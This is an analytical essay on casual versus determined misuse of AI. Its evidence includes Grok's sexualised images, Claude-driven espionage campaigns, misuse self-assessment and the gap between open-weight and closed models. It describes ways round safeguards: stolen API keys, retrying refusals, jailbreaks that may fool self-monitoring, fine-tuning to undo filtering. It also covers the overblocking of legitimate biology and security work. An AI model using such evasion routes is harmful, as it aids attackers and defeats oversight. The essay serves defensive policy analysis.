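These figures suggest that bans would help, but less than the concentration of cases among repeat users implies. If X had permanently banned each user after their first case in the data, it would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%), because the other 839 were first cases. Preventing first cases requires a safeguard that works before the image appears.

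Repeat users aren't necessarily determined, because they never had to persist if Grok did what they asked each time. The data contain only successful requests, so they don't show how many people gave up after a refusal. They also cover only part of Grok's public activity, so someone who appears once may have made dozens of images.

### The legal response

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and several countries temporarily banned Grok. The European Union opened an investigation of X and later amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

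The EU ban on AI nudification apps covers selling, providing or using a system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The law also requires providers of general systems to include adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), which make casual misuse harder.

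A large company with European customers has much more to lose from such a fine than an anonymous website does. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but an American precedent isn't encouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that after Congress passed a law against such images and a leading deepfake site closed in spring 2025, activity on three other forums rose above the projected level. The study did not measure deepfake activity across the whole internet.

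### Attackers who ran whole campaigns

The best-known case at the determined end is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that they got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The attackers had built software that let Claude run hacking tools, decide what to do next and move between stages of an attack without a person directing each step.

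Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes similar campaigns by criminals, students and a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause). The table compares several of the report's cases with the earlier campaign and the Grok images. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use Claude at the customer's expense.

| Case | Skill | Persistence | What failed | What caught it |
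|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | None needed | One or two requests for many users | Grok's refusals | Victims, journalists and regulators |
| 2025 espionage campaign | High; suspected state group | About thirty organisations attacked | Claude's refusals | Automated monitoring and investigators |
| Russian espionage group | High; custom tools | Rebuilt its tools when security software detected them | Claude's refusals | Anthropic's investigators |
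| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Experienced in data theft | About three weeks of attacks on one stolen API key | Refusals and control over who used the account | Anthropic's investigators, followed by bans |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Included two computing undergraduates, one a former security intern | Months of parallel work; about fifty organisations targeted | Claude's refusals | Anthropic's investigators, followed by bans |
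| French-speaking hacktivist | One person with programming skill | A month on stolen API keys; 42 targets | Refusals and control over who used the account | Anthropic's investigators |
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Media work | Daily output; changed approach after a refusal | Most refusals | A tip from outside researchers |

The Chinese-speaking group worked for months and the hacktivist for a month, far longer than any casual misuser would. The attacks also moved fast once they began. At one software company, the criminals went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets.

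The cases support the claim that AI lets one capable person do work that used to take a team. The hacktivist built a custom scanning tool, the student had worked at a security company, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. None resembles the novices in the laboratory trial, who started with almost no relevant experience. The cases therefore give less support to Anthropic's broader conclusion that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, which CyberScoop summarises as the end of the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals.

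People also kept control of important decisions, such as whom to attack and how to make money from stolen data. Some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on one of the Russian group's methods, which gives that part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

Stolen API keys are a particular problem for bans and identity checks. The developer may have verified the customer who owns the key, but the attacker is someone else, whose activity appears under the customer's name. If the developer cancels the key, the attacker can switch to another stolen one without passing an identity check.

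One criminal group tried to get past managed access, the strictest safeguard. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and in that case someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards.

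Determined misuse didn't always do much damage. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and supported the sites with more than 250 fake commenting accounts. Anthropic found little sign that real people were reading the articles. The agency had more resources and patience than nearly any Grok user, but a single sexualised image posted under a woman's photograph may have done more harm than most of the agency's articles.

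### Skill and risk among banned accounts

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the actor seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity caused or could have caused. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

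Technical skill predicted risk poorly. Its correlation with the other parts of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in them. The number of hacking techniques an account used was about as poor a predictor. The 2025 espionage group scored 100 while using 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

The tasks people gave Claude were more informative. About two-thirds used it to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one compromised computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A developer may therefore do better to watch for requests for help with a live break-in than to guess at a user's expertise.

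The study's selection of accounts could make skill look less important than it is. Guru and colleagues chose banned accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques used. If investigators look closely at anyone who seems expert, but at beginners only when they do something alarming, harmless beginners drop out of the data and the remaining ones look nearly as dangerous as the experts. A study of all users who attempted an attack might find a stronger link between skill and danger.

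The rise from 33% to 56% is also uncertain because, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, better detection may explain some of it. The score measures how concerning an account's use of AI was, so a higher share of risky accounts doesn't necessarily mean victims suffered more harm.

### Asking the model to check its own conversations

Anthropic has since added a way to look for misuse across far more conversations, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude replies to a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused the request and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

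On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Earlier counts of detected misuse were therefore too low, though the published figures don't show by how much.

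A 1% false-positive rate still produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and self-assessment caught 78% of them, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The priority rating lets reviewers start with the most serious cases.

The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't measure the share of all misuse that the system finds. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method can estimate total misuse. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment finds 780 of those plus 200 others. If the two detect misuse independently, there should be about 1,256 harmful conversations in all. Together they found 1,200, so about 56 remain undetected.

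The estimate fails if some attackers know how to make their conversations look harmless to both systems. There could be 50 such conversations or 5,000, and the calculation would give the same result. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises a related objection that a jailbreak which gets Claude to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. A separate classifier is at least not the model the attacker has already jailbroken. This is a good reason to keep separate classifiers, as Anthropic does, but self-assessment can still add to them if Claude interprets long conversations better than the classifiers do.

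### Who is missing from the records

Determined adversaries are greatly overrepresented in company reports. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Suppose there are 9,900 casual misusers and 100 determined ones, and a company writes about one in 1,000 of the casual group and half of the determined group. Its report would cover about 10 casual cases and 50 determined ones, so determined adversaries would make up five-sixths of the cases but only 1% of misusers.

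Public counts have the opposite bias. Researchers could study Grok's images because it posted them publicly, and people who wanted secrecy had reason to use the app instead. X refused Fontana and colleagues' request for research data, so they could collect only what ordinary visitors could see.

Among determined adversaries, careless ones are more likely to appear in the records. One of the ShinyHunters-linked criminals left a server address and several access codes exposed, which presumably made the operation easier to trace. Someone who makes fewer mistakes, asks for less help or uses an open-weight model may never appear in a company's report. The propagandist in the Central African Republic did most of the planning before sending Claude anything, and Anthropic began its investigation only after the outside tip. Guru and colleagues likewise found that the highest-risk accounts often looked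 ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used.

Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, which makes it harder to notice misuse spread over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a tool that looks for such patterns while the data stay in the customer's own cloud entered public testing only in November 2026.

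A company that shares its data may still withhold the parts that would reveal most about determined users. Anthropic let outside research groups study summaries of how people use Claude, but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. The groups of conversations it redacted or removed made up 4.28% of the conversations it reviewed for Stanford and 3.85% for Oxford. Withholding the descriptions was sensible because they could have helped other attackers, but without them outsiders are less able to judge how much effort those users made.

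There is even less evidence about biological attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a mistake left the company's contractors without its biology classifiers. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

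This is some evidence that people seeking help with a biological attack are rare, but it is weaker than the 133 million figure makes it seem. The contractors were mostly doing assigned work, so they weren't a cross-section of Claude's users, and a careful plotter could have avoided writing anything the model would flag. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

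## Whether determined attackers can go around a guarded model

Company records contain almost nothing about people who want to cause a catastrophe, so arguments about them rest on a few past attacks and on what else such people could use. The strongest argument against relying on friction has four premises:

1. Nearly all the risk of catastrophe comes from very few people.
2. Extra cost doesn't put those people off.
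3. They can get the same help elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model.
4. A safeguard reduces the risk from such a person only by making him give up or by denying him help that he can't get elsewhere.

If all four premises are true, a safeguard that stops only casual misusers leaves the risk of catastrophe about the same, even if it prevents many fake nudes. Commey assumes this result for sophisticated adversaries in a model of open releases. Anyone who thinks friction helps against catastrophe has to reject at least one premise.

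### How few people try

In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts only two known cases in which anyone other than a state tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, and the other was whoever posted letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001.

After Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No such attack had occurred by the time *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those forecasts, about 25 years after the cult was active.

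Two cases in roughly twenty years are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If attempts occur at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 85 years to one every three years. The count also misses attempts that nobody noticed. The Japanese authorities didn't notice Aum's first biological attacks at the time.

A more serious problem is that the number of attempts depends on how hard an attempt is. Someone who would like to release a pathogen but doesn't know how to begin isn't counted. If AI made the work easier, some of these people might start. Few people may have tried in the past partly because the work was so hard, so the small number of attempts can't show that making it easier is safe.

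### Determination without skill

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and gradually came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* by interviewing and exchanging letters with former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

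The cult's first attacks used biological agents. In 1990, after an expensive election campaign had won it almost no votes, it used trucks to spray what it hoped was a deadly toxin near two American naval bases, an airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Apparently nobody fell ill. One member fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. The cult tried anthrax in 1993 and then the toxin again, with no better results. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

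Aum succeeded only with sarin, a nerve agent. Its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Repeated failures had led the cult to change its method rather than give up. Pessimists about friction expect this kind of displacement.

The cult had far more determination than skill. The head of its biological programme had trained in veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he was unlikely to learn what was going wrong. Bleek calls the failure "over determined". The cult probably never had a dangerous organism, and it would probably have failed at a later step even if it had found one.

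*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* concludes that a mass-casualty biological attack may be much harder than many people have claimed. Bleek is more cautious because he attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. A better-organised group might avoid some of those mistakes, but we can't tell how many from one case.

Aum's history supports the claim that expense, effort and disappointment don't put such people off. Fear of exposure had more effect. The cult feared that ordering dangerous organisms from legitimate suppliers could lead the police to it, so it settled for less reliable sources. When police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in autumn 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

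Aum Shinrikyo didn't revive its biological programme until 1992, although the changing interests of its leader, Shoko Asahara, may explain part of the delay. CNAS describes the police pursuit as "remarkably lax", yet the few actions police took led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times.

An AI model might have helped Aum most by pointing out mistakes that its members didn't recognise or wouldn't admit. It is less clear whether a model could have supplied the practical skill Aum lacked, because few novices in the 2025 trial finished the core laboratory tasks, with or without AI.

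When an attacker faces several obstacles, modest help with all of them can be more useful than expert help with one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group faces five obstacles and has a 20% chance of getting past each, so its overall chance of success is about 0.03%. Expert help that raises one of the five chances to 80% brings the overall chance to 0.13%. Modest help that doubles all five brings it to 1%. Preventing an attacker from getting ordinary advice on a whole project may therefore matter more than blocking a few of the most alarming answers, which is a reason to worry about universal jailbreaks in particular.

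A model's refusal would hardly have stopped Aum, which had plenty of members and could have bought a jailbreak. Banning its account and sending the police might have, judging by how the cult reacted to the arrests. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and a monitor would not help if nobody read the conversations it flagged. In 1993, neighbours of one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

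### Skill without a cult

The anthrax letters of 2001 went to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, had sent the letters alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax had come from. The committee reviewed only the science in the FBI's case, so it didn't judge whether Ivins was guilty.

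If the FBI was right, one trained man with access to a government laboratory did what Aum, a rich cult with thousands of members, had failed to do for years. He also seems to have been less set on mass killing than Aum was, since some of the letters advised their readers to take penicillin.

Safeguards on an AI model would have made little difference to an attacker like this. He already knew the field, he would have passed an identity check, and questions about anthrax would have looked like part of his job. Laboratory controls, such as rules on who could handle dangerous organisms alone, might have stopped him. If the FBI was wrong about him, the letters still show that somebody had the ability, but they are much weaker evidence of what training or access such an attack requires.

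The argument against friction assumes that the few dangerous people are both determined and able, but in these two cases they had one quality without the other. AI is a particular worry with groups like Aum because it might give them the ability they can't buy. A safeguard that withholds this help can reduce the risk even if it deters no one, provided that the group can't get the same help from another model.

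### How soon open-weight models catch up

A determined adversary doesn't have to defeat a guarded model if he can download an unguarded one that is nearly as good. Researchers measure the lag between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the general lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

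AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight and frontier models in hacking at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar estimate in October for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on its general index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a different general index and found the shortest lag of these recent estimates.

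| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Combined hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
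| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Part of the spread comes from differences between the tests. AISI's narrow tasks test one skill at a time, while its simulated attacks require a model to plan and carry out many steps without help. One simulated attack has 32 steps across a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

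A model can also be close to the best on general tests but further behind at hacking. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models at hacking. A model can also lag less at hacking than it does overall. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar at hacking to one from February 2026, so its general lag is about two months longer than its hacking lag.

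The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public sets and eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. If so, public tests make open models look like better substitutes than they are.

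The gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle". Raschka also compares only models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

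For an attacker who wants an AI agent to run a whole attack, the long simulations are a better guide to the wait than a general index. In July they suggested a wait of about seven months, compared with four for help on a single step. More recent results suggest a shorter wait. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest.

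In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Five months later, anyone could download a model that matched it on those tests. By this measure, an open-weight model has matched the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in spring 2026. AISI had cautioned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether this would happen.

An attacker who has an open-weight model faces few further obstacles. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, and found that the model refused none of them.

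The substitutes are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models in AISI's comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Testers working for Anthropic had needed five days to get one Firefox exploit past the safeguards on a closed model. The tasks differed, and a published fix gives an attacker a head start, but $1,000 is still little to pay to avoid days of expert work.

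Strict safeguards can push defenders, as well as attackers, towards less guarded models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guarded American models declined to help. A company's monitors might notice an attacker who uses its service, but they can't see what he does with a downloaded model. Refusing a determined adversary can therefore make him harder to catch, which a count of blocked requests doesn't show.

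### Rebuilding and retraining biological tools

The hacking figures may not apply to biology, and AISI warns against extending them to other abilities. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well. But an attacker may also want specialised tools, such as models that design proteins, and developers can restrict access to these as they do with chatbots.

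An attacker might go around such a restriction by getting another AI system to rebuild the tool. In October 2026, AISI reported on a test in which coding agents tried to rebuild biological AI tools without full details of how the tools worked. If an agent can make a working copy from a scientific paper alone, an identity check on the original protects very little. The check protects more if a copy also needs unpublished data or a lot of computing power. A developer that restricts a biological tool also has to consider how much to publish about how the tool works.

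AISI also examined filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models. It found this filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training on new data). To restore the missing ability, someone has to find suitable data and know how to train the model.

Filtering is a real obstacle for a novice, who can't get around it by persuading the model, as they can with a refusal. It may delay a determined novice for a long time if nobody shares a retrained copy of the model, but only for an afternoon if somebody does.

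### What a delay is worth

A determined adversary can therefore get similar help with hacking elsewhere if he waits about half a year. But the conclusion that friction is useless against him depends on the claim that a safeguard works only by making him quit or by denying him help for good, and that claim is the weakest part of the argument. Fear of the police never made Aum quit, but it led the cult to close facilities and use worse suppliers. An attacker who turns to an older AI model to avoid detection also gets worse advice, which may add months to his laboratory work.

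How much a lone plotter exposes himself depends on where he runs the substitute model. The largest open-weight models need more powerful hardware than most people own, so he would probably have to rent it, leaving payment records with a company that could be asked about him. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. He can then run one at home, where nobody outside the house sees his questions.

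A delay also gives everyone else time to prepare. In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between an ability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to everyone. She argued that governments should use this time to make society more resilient instead of trying to stop the spread indefinitely. AISI similarly describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the strongest closed models.

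Preparing during the delay matters more than the delay itself. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new AI ability would add one catastrophe every ten years once anyone could use it, and that safeguards on closed models hold until open-weight models catch up six months later. If attackers don't make up the lost time, the delay prevents 0.05 catastrophes on average. If governments and companies also use the six months to cut the added risk by a tenth for the following ten years, they prevent another 0.1, or another 0.5 if they cut it by half. If attackers simply wait for the open-weight model, only the preparation can prevent any catastrophes.

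Safeguards on a closed model can give society a buffer until an open-weight model catches up, but only if they hold against determined adversaries during that time. If an expert can jailbreak the closed model in ten minutes, society gets almost no time, even if the safeguards stop every casual misuser. The strong results of recent red-team tests on Anthropic's models suggest that a buffer of several months is possible for some kinds of misuse.

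A delay of a few months can help computer security, because defenders can use a closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar one. Some evidence suggests this is happening. After researchers disclosed a series of serious flaws in October 2026, Lambert (2026) guessed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that defenders were finding and fixing flaws faster behind the scenes. He took reports of overworked security staff as a sign that the system was working. His guess is reasonable, but staff would also be overworked if attackers were winning.

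The Firefox result shows how such preparation can fail. Attackers can learn where a flaw is from its published fix, then use a model like GLM-5.3 to build an attack before the repaired version reaches users. To benefit from the buffer, software companies therefore have to deliver fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

Biological defenses are harder to prepare in the same period, because developing vaccines, building stockpiles and improving ventilation in public buildings usually take years. Governments could bring in some measures sooner if they had the rules ready, such as requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. If biology has a lag like the one in hacking, a government that began planning only after Anthropic's June 2026 warning about its newest model's biological abilities would have had until about the end of the year to prepare.

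### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think the main defences against misuse belong outside AI models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they give the example of a model writing a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the text may be identical. The recipient's email provider can check the sender's address, the links and how many other people received the same message. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, since everyone then depends on those companies never failing.

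Defences outside the model have a large advantage over safeguards on it. An email filter works equally well whether the fraudster used a guarded chatbot, a jailbreak or a downloaded model, so it hardly matters how quickly open-weight models catch up. The same is true of laboratory rules, checks on DNA orders and police work. These defences also work against people who need no AI, like the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

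Missing context limits a model most when it sees only a single message. A developer that monitors an account for weeks sees much more, and Anthropic's investigators have recognised whole espionage campaigns this way. Monitoring helps less with a malicious microbiologist, whose conversations may resemble his colleagues' for months. A supplier also has difficulty telling him apart from his colleagues if he orders only what his legitimate research would need.

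Defences outside the model also take time to become effective. Email filters improved because fraudsters sent billions of messages and providers could learn from the ones that got through. Society can't let engineered pandemics happen in order to learn from them, so it has to build those defences in advance and test them with exercises. This makes it hard to know how well they would work. A safeguard on a model has some of the same uncertainty, but the developer can pay people to attack it every week and repair it within days.

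For hacking, the disagreement is largely about how fast organisations fix their systems. Strong safeguards on closed models give defenders valuable time if most important systems can be fixed in the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up. But if hospitals and power companies take two years, the safeguards mainly postpone the damage, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effort should go first into securing those organisations.

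For biology, much depends on whether existing open-weight models can supply what a group like Aum lacked. If they can, safeguards on newer closed models protect only against plots that need a more capable model, and nearly all other protection has to come from outside the models. If only the newest closed models can supply it, strong safeguards on them can hold off a group like Aum until open-weight models catch up.

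The models in the 2025 laboratory trial didn't help novices complete the core tasks, but open-weight models have since overtaken them on general tests. Repeating the trial with the best open-weight models now available, and including people with some scientific training, would give better evidence on this question than another jailbreak test.

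## How developers set different safeguards for different users

Developers can't wait for such a trial, because each new model needs safeguards on the day it comes out. They decide in advance whom a model must not help and set thresholds for this in their safety policies. Once a model seems able to help those people, the developer has to add stronger safeguards.

### Whom the thresholds describe

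Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could give people with a basic technical background significant help with known weapons. The second, CB-2, covers models that could substitute for the scarce experts who can develop new weapons.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in the April 2025 version of its framework. Its "High" threshold covers helping people with basic relevant training make a known biological or chemical threat, and its "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes attackers by their resources instead. A model reaches its threshold if its help lets people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale.

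A description based on training covers different people from one based on resources. Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars but little practical skill, so it fits the Anthropic and OpenAI descriptions better than Google's. Zhang's radicalised microbiology student, who has less than $1,000, clearly fits Google's description but already has more than basic training.

None of these thresholds depends on how persistent a user is. Developers account for persistence when they design the safeguards. Anthropic wanted those on Claude Fable 5 to withstand "sustained and sophisticated attempts" at evasion, because it expected criminals who could make money from the model to keep trying. The thresholds cover only severe harm, so the teenager who wants a fake nude falls under ordinary usage rules.

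A developer can set stricter safeguards than a threshold requires. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not replace scarce experts, but it still blocked far more biology requests on the public version than it had on earlier models. It worried about well-resourced people seeking help with risky research, and about how quickly models were improving at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

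Adding safeguards before a model is shown to cross a risk threshold makes sense when nobody can say exactly where that threshold lies. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to explain what test result would have put its newest model above CB-2. But blocking early also restricts legitimate biologists because of a danger that may not exist yet.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. On June 9 it gave those organisations Mythos 5 and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 and has the same price, but its safeguards are stricter.

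When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. The same happens when someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model. This fallback makes false positives less harmful, because the user still gets an answer from the older model.

An attacker who triggers the classifier still reaches a capable fallback model, so that model needs its own safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model. That is a fairly good result for Anthropic, since those attacks didn't use the stronger model's abilities.

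For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The table describes Fable 5 as it stood in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
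| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security fixes, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistakes |

The high-risk category contains much of what security professionals do all day.

Requests don't divide neatly into these categories, so any boundary Anthropic chooses will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that it blocks.

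Suppose people send a million security requests in a week, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose also that a safeguard with a narrow margin blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the others, or about 10,000, while one with a wide margin blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 10% of the others, or about 100,000. The wide margin then blocks about 10,000 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Few people would accept that trade-off to stop a scam message, but many would if one harmful request in a thousand led to a disaster on the scale of a long national power cut.

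The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that are probably harmless, and the attacker has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. This helps most against casual misusers, who stop at the first jailbreak that works. Determined adversaries will keep going, but they have to make each request look very clearly safe, which limits what they can ask.

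### What legitimate users lost

At launch the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected users unevenly. Someone who writes marketing copy might never see it, while a security researcher might see it in almost every session. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote on X that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". SC Media also quotes Matt Suiche, a security veteran, who found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards, although Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use.

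Biologists were worse off, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Launching with the broad block seems reasonable for a developer with many customers outside biology, provided the block is temporary.

Anthropic narrowed the block on August 7. It had rewritten the rules that its biology classifier learns from, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

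If the new classifier still catches nearly all the requests that Anthropic considers risky, then at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks protected nobody. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions had stopped mid-task and that the over-blocking had become a running joke. The update carries some risk, because modest help with every step of a project might have been useful to a group like Aum, and some of that help is ordinary biology. But such a group could already have got most of it from a textbook or from Opus 5.

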